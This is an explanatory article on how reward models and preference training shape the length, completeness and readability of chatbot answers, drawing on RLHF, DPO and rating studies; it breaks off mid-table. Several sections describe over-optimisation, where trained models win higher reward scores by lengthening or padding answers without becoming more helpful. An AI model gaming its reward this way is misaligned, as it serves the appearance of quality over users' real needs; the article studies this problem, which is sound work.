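# Reward models and the readability of AI writing: why completeness can be rewarded over clarity

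## How is a language model's writing scored during training?

A reward model is a program that takes a question and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how much people would like the answer. Companies use these numbers to train the language models behind chatbots. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. The scoring therefore affects how long the answers are, how much they cover and how easy they are to read.

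Readers complain that the resulting text is either padded, with too many words for its content, or dense, with so much content for its words that they have to slow down or reread. Padding was the usual complaint about early chatbots. More recently, *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) reports a widespread sense that AI text has become harder to follow, and opens with an example sentence containing the phrase "reader-patience budget". Researchers have traced padding to scoring in some detail, but the cause of density is less settled.

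A language model's writing is scored late in training, during a stage developers call post-training. Before that, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text, which teaches it to continue documents but not to answer people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the difference post-training makes with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A model that had completed only the first stage named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. A model with post-training named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

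### Training on human preferences

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the standard method, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts for the model to imitate. The resulting model then produced several answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the contractors, now acting as raters, ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Each ranking can be split into preference pairs, which consist of two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one the rater ranked higher. Ranking four answers gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36.

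Two raters looking at the same pair agreed only about 73% of the time. The raters also hadn't written the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that a rater may misread what the user wanted. A rater paid to compare answers may also judge readability differently from someone who needs to act on one.

Next comes the reward model. Its usual basis is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. Suppose each answer has a hidden strength, a positive number *p*, and that answer A beats answer B with probability *p*<sub>A</sub> / (*p*<sub>A</sub> + *p*<sub>B</sub>). Writing each strength as *e* raised to the power of a score *r* turns this into

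$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *r*(*x*, A) is the score of answer A, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would change no prediction.

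Training adjusts the reward model so that the answers raters chose score above the ones they rejected. For each pair, the training program computes the loss −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>w</sub>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>l</sub>)), where *y*<sub>w</sub> is the winning answer and *y*<sub>l</sub> the losing one. It then changes the model to reduce the average loss. The loss is about 0.13 if the winning answer scores two points higher than the losing one, and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of raters whose judgments they had trained on 72% of the time and those of unfamiliar raters 70% of the time, close to how well the raters predicted one another.

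A preference pair records which answer a rater preferred but not why. The rater may have found it clearer, more complete or friendlier. The reward model can learn to favor any feature that correlates with being preferred, including length. It has a length bias if its scores rise or fall with length when quality is equal. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check" and "a proxy objective of what looks good to humans" in remarks that Willison (2024) reposted.

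In the last step the language model trains against these scores. Researchers call the model at this stage the policy. It writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. The goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

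π is the policy, and π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that it gives answer *y* to prompt *x*. *D* is the collection of prompts, and 𝔼 denotes an average over prompts and the policy's own answers, so the first term is the average reward. The second term is the KL penalty, also averaged over the prompts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*<sub>KL</sub>, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, π<sub>ref</sub>, which is normally the policy before this stage of training. It is the average of log [π(*y* | *x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*)] over answers the policy writes, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. β sets the strength of the penalty.

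The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on. If the language model is optimised too far against the reward model, the score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers peaks and then falls. Lambert calls this over-optimisation, and one of his examples is a wordy, confident answer that scores well without being more helpful.

The recipe worked well by its own measure, since raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size. But Ouyang and colleagues list long, hedging answers to simple questions among the model's remaining mistakes.

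### Other sources of reward

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same preference pairs and skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the goal above has an exact solution: the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β). Turn that around and the reward becomes β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*)] plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can apply to the policy directly:

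$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly when the policy currently ranks the rejected answer higher. The raters' preferences still shape the policy, but more directly.

The rater can also be an AI judge, a language model that compares or grades answers. Lambert estimates that an AI comparison costs less than a cent, while a human one costs a dollar or more. His rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgements are consistent but more biased. An AI judge's bias towards some feature of style will therefore run through the whole dataset instead of averaging out.

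Verifiable rewards replace judgments of taste with an automatic check of the answer. Lambert's example is a request for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A short script extracts the final number from the answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. The reward is the same whether the explanation before that number is clear or garbled. For code, the check is usually a set of tests that the program must pass. This method produced the reasoning models of 2025 and after, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Many of their developers dropped the KL penalty, because an automatic check is harder to exploit than a reward model, and many added a length penalty, which lowers the reward for using more words or tokens. Developers often combine methods. The last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, an early and influential reasoning model, mixed verifiable rewards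 with reward models fitted to general preferences.

Rubrics are used for questions that have no single right answer but where the parts of a good answer can be identified. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model used a reference answer to write between 7 and 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, and labelled them essential, important, optional or pitfall. An AI judge then grades each answer against the list. In the version described in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge marks each criterion yes or no, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns, including credit for avoiding the listed faults. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a museum curator's request in which one criterion requires exactly five artefacts and another requires no unnecessary detail.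 The judge can check the first by counting, but which details are unnecessary is a matter of opinion. *Autorubric* (2026) notes that rubric rewards can be inspected but lack the certainty of a programmed check.

### Length, completeness and clarity

Length is the number of words or tokens in an answer. Completeness is the share of the relevant points that the answer covers. Clarity, or readability, is how easily the intended reader can understand and use the answer. It depends on the reader, because a specialist may easily understand a phrase that confuses a newcomer. Padding is text that adds length but no useful content.

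*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, gives an example of dense writing: "adaptation of the user interface" becomes "user interface adaptation". This saves two words but leaves the reader to work out how the three nouns fit together. Clark and colleagues add other devices, such as dropping an optional "that" or using a noun as a verb ("calendar it"). These are harmless now and then, but when used often they leave the reader with work the writer could have done.

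Checkability, which some papers call legibility, is how easily a reader can tell whether an answer is right. It overlaps with clarity, but a clear sentence can still make a claim that the reader has no way to test.

Suppose someone asks: "I left cooked rice on the counter overnight. Can I reheat it and eat it?" A full answer makes four points: the rice should be thrown away, bacteria may have grown in it and left a poison, reheating does not remove the poison, and next time the rice should go into the fridge within an hour. The table gives four possible answers and their Flesch Reading Ease scores, where a higher score means easier text.

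| Version | Answer | Words | Points covered | Flesch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief but incomplete | No. Throw it away. | 4 | 1 of 4 | 99 |
| Padded | That is a great question, and a lot of people ask it. Food safety is a big topic, and it is always worth a thought. When it comes to rice that has been out all night, the short answer is no. It is best to be safe, so you should throw it away. I hope that helps! | 57 | 1 of 4 | 100 |
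| Dense | Toss it. Room temp spore growth leaves toxin a reheat won't clear. Next time, fridge it inside the hour. | 19 | 4 of 4 | 102 |
| Clear | No, throw it away. Rice can carry bacteria that survive boiling. In a warm room they grow overnight and can leave a poison in the rice. Reheating does not destroy that poison. Next time, put the rice in the fridge within an hour of cooking it. | 46 | 4 of 4 | 83 |

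The brief answer and the dense answer are both short, but only the dense one is hard to follow. You have to work out that "room temp spore growth" is a single thing, that "a reheat won't clear" describes the toxin, and that spores have something to do with bacteria. The clear answer makes the same four points as the dense one in more than twice as many words. Length and clarity are different things, so the effect of cutting depends on where you start. Cutting the padded answer down to the brief one improves it, while cutting the clear answer turns it into the dense one.

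The Flesch scores put the clear answer last. The formula explains why:

$$206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

The readability formula measures only sentence length and word length. The clear answer loses marks for "bacteria", "reheating" and two sentences of 14 or 15 words, while "spore" counts as easy because it has one syllable. The formula doesn't account for the order of the points, what the writer chose to stress, or whether the reader knows the terms.

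Practitioners have criticised readability formulas for decades. AHRQ's *Tip 6. Use Caution With Readability Formulas for Quality Reports*, guidance from a US health agency, warns of their "narrow and mechanical focus". Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *How to measure readability?* calls most of them good approximations, but notes that they ignore organisation and formatting and that readers do not always know short words. Effortmark's *Readability Formulas* objects that they ignore what words mean.

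A readability score can also mostly reflect sentence length. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), average answer length ranged from 72 words for one model to 150 for another, though the models wrote at a broadly similar reading level. Denser answers at first seemed more likely to be correct, but the link disappeared once the analysis held length constant, because the Spanish readability formulas depend heavily on sentence length.

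*Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) tested readability scores most directly, by comparing them with the eye movements of adults reading English. Traditional formulas, commercial school products and leading language models all predicted reading ease poorly for both native and non-native speakers. They did worse than the simple word properties that psycholinguists use to predict reading times. A rise or fall in a model's Flesch score is therefore weak evidence that its prose has become easier or harder to read.

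## Do people comparing two answers prefer the longer, fuller one?

On average, people prefer the longer answer, though usually by a moderate margin. Part of that preference is reasonable, because a longer answer often says more. Raters differ, and one large group of crowd workers showed hardly any preference for length.

### How much does length count?

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) made an early measurement in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using the method OpenAI later applied to InstructGPT, and asked raters to choose between the model's summary and one written by the post's author. They kept only posts whose author-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, partly to limit the effect of length.

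OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that raters "tended to prefer longer summaries" and that the models came to write summaries of the maximum length allowed. Raters chose the larger trained model's summary over the human-written one about 70% of the time, and about 65% once the researchers controlled for length. An even split would be 50%, so length accounts for roughly a quarter of the model's lead over the human writers. It also accounts for about a third of the model's lead over a same-sized model trained only to imitate human summaries.

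A good deal of the improvement, then, came from completeness, and less than half came from length. Raters also scored the summaries for coverage, accuracy and coherence (how easy the summary is to read on its own), and the trained model improved on all three, but most on coverage. One of its summaries, of a post about a first date at the beach, ends "I'm a bit nervous and excited. Thanks!" The first sentence reports something from the post and the second is padding. The 48-token limit left little room for more padding, so the study is a weak guide to answers that run to several paragraphs.

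Longer answers appear in the votes of Chatbot Arena, a public website where users type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. The site ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, giving each model a strength *β*. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that ran the site, added four features of style to the formula: the length of the answer and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The chance that model A beats model B becomes

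$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right)$$

Here *f*<sub>k,A</sub> is the amount of feature *k* in A's answer, and *γ*<sub>k</sub> is the average weight voters give to that feature. Dividing by the sum makes a 20-token difference count for more when the answers are short. Before normalising, the gap is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. Because the regression estimates the style weights and the model strengths together, *β* measures how well a model does against opponents of similar style.

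In LMSYS's regression, length had a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, a one-unit advantage in length on the normalised scale raises the chance of winning the vote from 50% to 56%. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so some of the apparent preference for lists is probably due to length.

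A small edge on each vote can move a model a long way up or down a crowded leaderboard. These are some of the overall ranks before and after the adjustment:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
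| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Both small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell in the rankings. On a subset of hard prompts, GPT-4o mini dropped from fourth to eleventh, while Claude 3 Opus rose from fourteenth to seventh.

The leaderboard, now called Arena, has since adjusted for more features. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emoji and the answer's emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also controls for style, and the automatic benchmark AlpacaEval has a version that corrects for length. The Arena coefficient can reflect quality as well as bias. LMSYS points out that some things, such as working through a reasoning problem step by step, make an answer both longer and better, and the regression cannot separate that improvement from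 a liking for length.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares answers that the same person rated for the same prompt. It uses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people held conversations with language models. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the person who wrote it rated every answer from 1 to 100. Of the twelve text features measured, length had the strongest link to the ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.6 points higher, after allowing for the other features and for which model wrote it. For lists and headings, the difference was 1.9 points. Later in the conversations, people rated two answers from the same model, and the longer answer's advantage shrank to 1.8 points.

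The median answer in PRISM was 57 words long, so "longer" often meant a full paragraph instead of two sentences. Someone who wanted more than 57 words in 2023 might well want fewer than 600 now. This fits the participants' written comments, in which at least 24% of them asked at some point for a longer or more detailed answer and at least 7% asked for a shorter one. These figures are minimums because the software that sorted the comments missed most requests of both kinds. People who asked for brevity also gave length less weight in their ratings, including in later conversations, and the differences between people were fairly stable. A single reward model trained on everyone's ratings averages over those differences.

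### What raters notice

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave the same answers to two groups of crowd workers to find out what earns a high mark. One group checked each answer for ten kinds of error. The other marked it from 1 to 5 on whatever grounds they liked, imagining how happy they would be as the user. Refusing to answer lowered the overall mark most, much more than factual errors did.

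In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write in different tones, then checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. In answers written to sound authoritative, crowd workers flagged factual errors 2.2% of the time, while the researchers found them in 24.6%. The figures were 4.3% and 20.3% for answers in the models' ordinary tone, and 7.1% and 12.5% for cautious answers. A confident tone made the crowd workers more likely to miss errors. More confident answers also tended to get higher overall marks, with a correlation of 0.68.

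The result most relevant to density is that answers raters judged more complex in their wording also tended to get higher marks, with a correlation of 0.53. Some of those higher marks may be deserved, since Hosking and colleagues found fewer factual errors in answers written with technical vocabulary (18.6%) than in answers written as if for a child (25.0%). But the raters evidently did not mark answers down much for difficult wording. Marks also rose as answers got longer, until the answers began to repeat themselves, and then fell.

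Experts judge answers differently from crowd workers. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to choose between pairs of paragraph-length answers and explain each choice. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question. The researchers compared 50 of their explanations with 50 from crowd workers who had judged answers for WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions using web pages. Experts brought up factual accuracy 36 times and crowd workers 20 times. Experts based their choice on completeness 12 times and crowd workers 6 times. Crowd workers more often based their choice on conciseness or specific detail, and they liked short, direct answers even when those answers left things out.

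Experts may favor longer answers more than crowd workers do. Xu and colleagues also checked how often people chose the longer of two answers. Experts chose it 68% of the time. WebGPT crowd workers chose it 57% of the time when models had written both answers and 52% when a person had written one of them, which is close to chance. The samples of explanations are small, and the two groups judged different questions, so the exact difference may not hold up. If it does, a developer who replaces crowd workers with specialists should expect the reward for completeness to increase.

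Ease of understanding was the most common deciding reason in both groups, ahead of accuracy and completeness. So raters do favor clear writing to some extent, at least when they read closely and the answers are meant for laypeople, as these were.

### Is it the words or the content?

One objection to the idea of length bias is that longer answers are often better because they say more. A rater who prefers the fuller of two accurate answers to a medical question is doing the job properly. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which tested AI systems that search the web and write long reports, offers some support for this objection. Longer reports from ChatGPT and Gemini tended to meet more of the criteria on a checklist, but the correlations were weak, at about 0.20 to 0.28, so length accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in scores.

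Testing whether people prefer longer answers requires changing length while holding content fixed, or at least breaking the usual link between length and quality. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 draft responses to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, set by instructions about depth, precision, completeness and similar virtues. Practising lawyers who compared the drafts in pairs picked the one of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, but that draft was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs.

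So the researchers reversed the lengths. They kept the best draft and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, which was now longer than the best draft by the same number of words it had been shorter. If the best draft had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the new version had about 1,300. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of these pairs. The best draft's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, so the lawyers now chose the draft intended to be worse more often than not.

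Yang and colleagues split the original advantage into a part *L* that goes with length and a part *Q* that doesn't, assuming that being longer helps a draft as much as being shorter hurts it:

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703, \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

Solving these gives *L* = 13.3 percentage points and *Q* = 7.0. About two thirds of the better draft's lead was therefore associated with length, and with drafts of equal length it would have won about 57% of the time. The two-thirds estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 94%. Some of the length effect may also reflect quality rather than bias, because a model that has to write 1,300 words instead of 700 may add useful analysis as well as filler, and the lawyers may have been rewarding the analysis.

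*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) came closer to holding content constant. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one trait at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per trait, and the majority vote decided the winner. Averaged over the five traits, the correlation between having more of the trait and winning the human vote was −0.12, a slight dislike. That average doesn't isolate length, and the rewrites didn't always keep the content the same. In the paper's example of a lengthened answer, about the benefits of exercise, the longer version is much wordier but also adds some particulars, such as "at least 30 minutes daily".

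*JudgmentBench* and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* lengthened answers in different ways, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers saw a weaker draft rewritten from scratch at greater length, with room for new points. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, people mostly saw the same points made in more words, or in vaguer or more technical ones. Together, the results suggest that raters reward extra content, or the appearance of it, more than extra words. If so, people mainly prefer completeness, and length is a visible sign of it.

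*Judging the Judges* (2026) used a cleaner design, but it tested AI judges rather than people. In one set of pairs the longer answer added only filler, and in another it was more complete. Three of the judges leaned towards the filler, though they also recognised the more complete answer at least 88% of the time. Showing the same pairs to human raters would answer the objection far better than any regression can.

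### Why a rater might favour the fuller answer

The side-by-side layout may be part of the explanation. When the brief answer about leftover rice ("No. Throw it away.") is next to the clear one, a rater sees at once that the brief one doesn't mention reheating. A hard sentence is less obvious, because the rater has to notice the effort of reading it and then mark the answer down for it. Yang and colleagues provide indirect evidence that differences are easier to see in pairs. Their lawyers recovered the intended order of quality 66.9% of the time when comparing drafts, but only 54.2% of the time when scoring each draft separately against a rubric, and the comparisons took less than half as long. However, the scoring method changed along with the layout, so either could explain the gap, and the difference the lawyers saw more clearly may have been length. A proper test would ask for the same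 overall verdict on the same answers, shown alone to some raters and in pairs to others.

Raters also don't have to use the answer they choose. Someone following instructions for a tax form is slowed down by every unnecessary or tangled paragraph, while a rater can note that an answer looks thorough and move on. None of these studies tested whether this difference affects which answer people prefer. The participants in PRISM and the voters on Chatbot Arena wrote their own prompts and still leaned towards longer answers, so the preference doesn't depend on judging a stranger's question. But people can write a prompt without needing the answer. An experiment could have raters carry out a task with each answer before they vote.

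The evidence better supports a third explanation, that people treat length as a sign of qualities that take effort to check. Hosking and colleagues asked crowd workers to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, and paid them 60 pence per pair of answers. The workers typically earned more than £13 an hour, so they spent less than three minutes on two answers and a list of possible errors, which left little time for looking anything up. In the PRISM ratings that Chen and colleagues analysed, people perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, much as chatbot users place more confidence in long explanations. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* responded to which draft was longer, but the researchers detected no response to how much longer it was. The better draft won 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. If the lawyers had been weighing up the extra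 material, the amount of it would presumably have affected their choices.

Raters' instructions also matter. They usually ask for helpfulness, and the Reddit summaries were judged on how well they conveyed the post to someone who couldn't read the original, which favours coverage. In a later OpenAI project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), researchers told raters to treat each summary's length as a budget. To score higher, a 200-token summary had to make better use of its 200 tokens than a 100-token summary made of its 100. Under that instruction, length had no significant effect on the ratings, though the texts and length limits differed from those of the Reddit study, so the instruction may not fully explain the result. Hosking and colleagues similarly found that crowd workers who had first gone through the list of errors gave overall marks that followed those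 errors more closely. Their other group, which was given neither the list nor a request for thoroughness, still preferred longer answers up to a point. Instructions can evidently weaken the preference for length, but they are not its only source.

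## How does a mild preference for length become a strong one?

If raters only slightly prefer longer answers, training can still produce a model that writes long answers almost every time. First, the reward model may rely on length more heavily than the raters did. Training then shifts the language model towards whatever scores highest, even if the lead is small. Experiments published between 2023 and 2025 show both effects. Newer reward models give length much less weight, and in some tests they score the shorter answer higher.

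### The arithmetic of a 60% preference

Suppose raters compare two equally good answers to the same prompt and choose the longer one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that split corresponds to a gap between the two scores of

$$r(x,\text{long}) - r(x,\text{short}) = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

A reward model that learns this gap has made no mistake, because it correctly predicts that raters will split 60 to 40. The exaggeration comes when the policy trains against the scores. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy π* weights each answer's starting probability by exp(score/β), so the odds of the long answer against the short one become

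$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{long}\mid x)}{\pi^*(\text{short}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{long}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{short}\mid x)} \times 1.5^{\,1/\beta}$$

With β at 0.05, the odds of the longer answer rise by a factor of 1.5 to the 20th power, or about 3,300. A policy that initially wrote the two answers equally often would end up writing the short one about once in 3,300 attempts. Even a policy that initially wrote the long answer only once in a thousand attempts would end up writing it 77% of the time.

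The table shows how often the best policy would write the longer answer, if it began by writing the two equally often.

| β | Raters prefer the longer answer 55% of the time | Raters prefer it 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 98% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 99.97% |

When β is 1, the policy reproduces the raters' split. At any lower value, it exaggerates the split. The KL penalty does little to stop this, because always giving one of two equally likely answers is not a large departure from the starting model. At β = 0.05, giving the preferred answer 99.97% of the time instead of 50% adds about 0.03 points of penalty and raises the average score by about 0.20.

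The calculation assumes that the two answers differ only in length, that the reward model has learned the gap exactly, that nobody has rescaled the scores, and that training runs until it reaches the best policy. Training usually stops well short of that policy, because runs end after a limited number of updates and developers cap the length of answers. The policy also learns only from answers it writes, so an answer that the starting model would produce once in a million attempts may never come up. Most real answers also differ in quality. If the reward model scores the shorter answer a full point higher for accuracy, that answer still scores higher overall despite the longer one's 0.41-point advantage for length. The figure of 3,300 is therefore an upper limit on the effect of this one preference.

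### What happened in training

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from preference training comes from length. They started with 7-billion-parameter models that could already answer questions, and trained them against reward models fitted to three sets of preference pairs. The WebGPT preferences came from human raters, and the Stack preferences came from upvotes on technical questions at Stack Exchange. For the third set, RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair, one of them under a prompt designed to make it less helpful.

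They set β to 0.04, at which the 60% example would multiply the odds by about 25,000. Lengths in the table are in tokens.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer was longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
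| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

Answers became longer in all three settings. The Stack answers might have grown further, but they had already reached the researchers' limit of about 256 tokens.

To calculate the last row, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each band. If the model had learned to write better answers of a given length, rewards within the bands would have risen. On WebGPT they barely rose, and almost all of the gain came from answers moving into longer bands. Length also accounted for most of the gain on RLCD and about half of it on Stack. The WebGPT figure is less exact than it looks, because few answers from before and after training fell into the same bands. In a second run with a stronger KL penalty, where the lengths overlapped more, 15% of the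 gain was not due to length.

The bands measure only length, and some of the extra words may have been useful. The researchers' sample answers include both useful content and padding. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the original model gave one sentence about muscle memory. The trained model gave seven, which covered safety concerns, medical conditions and medication before concluding that it was mostly "a matter of choice and comfort". When asked which of four mixtures a magnet would separate, the original model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The trained model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then spent several sentences on the other options. Its answer was more useful than the original, although it could have stopped much sooner.

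### Where the reward model exaggerates

WebGPT answers grew the most in proportion to their starting length, and WebGPT's reward model had the strongest correlation with length. The arithmetic of the 60% example can't fully explain these results. By that arithmetic, the effect should have been largest on RLCD, whose preference pairs leaned most towards length, and smallest on WebGPT. Differences in starting length and the cap on Stack answers make the comparison rough, but something else must have strengthened the preference on WebGPT.

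Singhal and colleagues trace the stronger preference for length to the reward model. On WebGPT, it predicted raters' choices only 61.5% of the time, less than six points better than always choosing the longer answer. For most pairs in all three datasets, the reward models gave the two answers nearly equal scores. When they did score one answer much higher, it was usually the longer one, even when raters had chosen the other.

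How strongly length correlates with reward depends on what else the reward model can detect. If it could detect accuracy, relevance and good explanation, its scores would depend mostly on those, and a slight preference for length would hardly show. When it detects little besides length, a preference that is mild among raters can dominate the reward before the policy has trained at all. A reward model with 13 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate than one with 7 billion.

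Strengthening the KL penalty had mixed effects on answer length. Singhal and colleagues raised β from 0.04 to 0.12, which in the 60% example cuts the multiplier from about 25,000 to 29. The average WebGPT answer fell from 230 tokens to 120, as the arithmetic would suggest. But Stack answers still averaged 250 tokens, and RLCD answers grew slightly, to an average of 97. DPO, which has no separate reward model, also lengthened answers in all three settings, though less than the standard method did.

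Reinforcement learning does not automatically cause this growth, however. When the researchers trained a reward model to favour harmless answers instead of helpful ones, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and training with it did not make answers longer. A short refusal is often harmless, so there was little to gain from writing more.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues also removed the reward model and rewarded length by itself. An answer *y* earned

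$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

where *L* is a target length: 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward is highest at the target and falls on either side of it. AI judges then compared each trained model's answers with those of the model it had started from, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
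| Reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |
| Reward for length alone, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |

A formula that didn't use an answer's content did about as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of preferences. The researchers acknowledge that the AI judges may themselves favour length. But this can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD without a clear improvement.

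Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is responsible. The easiest way to lengthen an answer is to repeat things, but the penalty discourages repetition because the starting model would not normally write that way. The policy then has to lengthen its answers in some other way, for instance by describing more. Without the penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD grew longer still and won less often. The hypothesis would explain why training for length can improve completeness as well as add padding, though the researchers measured neither directly.

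In WebGPT, the learned reward also seems to have added a lot of length for little gain. The policy trained on it wrote 230 tokens on average and won 58% of comparisons, while the policy trained on length alone wrote 118 tokens and won 56%. Even that small difference may not reflect better answers, because the judges may have preferred longer ones to begin with.

The benefit of rewarding length doesn't last through longer training. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) tried to imitate the strong reward model StarlingRM-34B with a readable formula. They started with the number of words divided by 100 and added other features one at a time. Every 500 training steps, they checked whether a policy trained on the formula also scored higher with StarlingRM.

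With length as the only reward, StarlingRM's scores rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell for the rest of the run, even as the length reward kept rising. Singhal and colleagues generally trained for 150 to 200 steps and never for more than 400, so Kim and Seo suggest that the earlier experiment ended before the decline. Reward design may also have contributed to the different results, since the earlier reward stopped rising at a target length, while the newer one increased with every extra word.

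Kim and Seo then multiplied the length reward by the share of three-word sequences that were not repeats, which reduced the decline. Also multiplying by a measure of the answer's relevance to the question reduced it further. For open questions, such as how to make a good first impression, their final formula rewarded length, relevance and lack of repetition. For closed questions, such as how many films are in a series, it ignored length and rewarded similarity to a reference answer. StarlingRM's scores rose almost in step with this formula's.

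The next table compares policies trained from the same starting model on prompts about being helpful. GPT-4 judged which responses won and which sentences were relevant.

| Reward | Average tokens | Relevant sentences | Repetition score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 126 | 85.9% | 0.05 | 15.9% |
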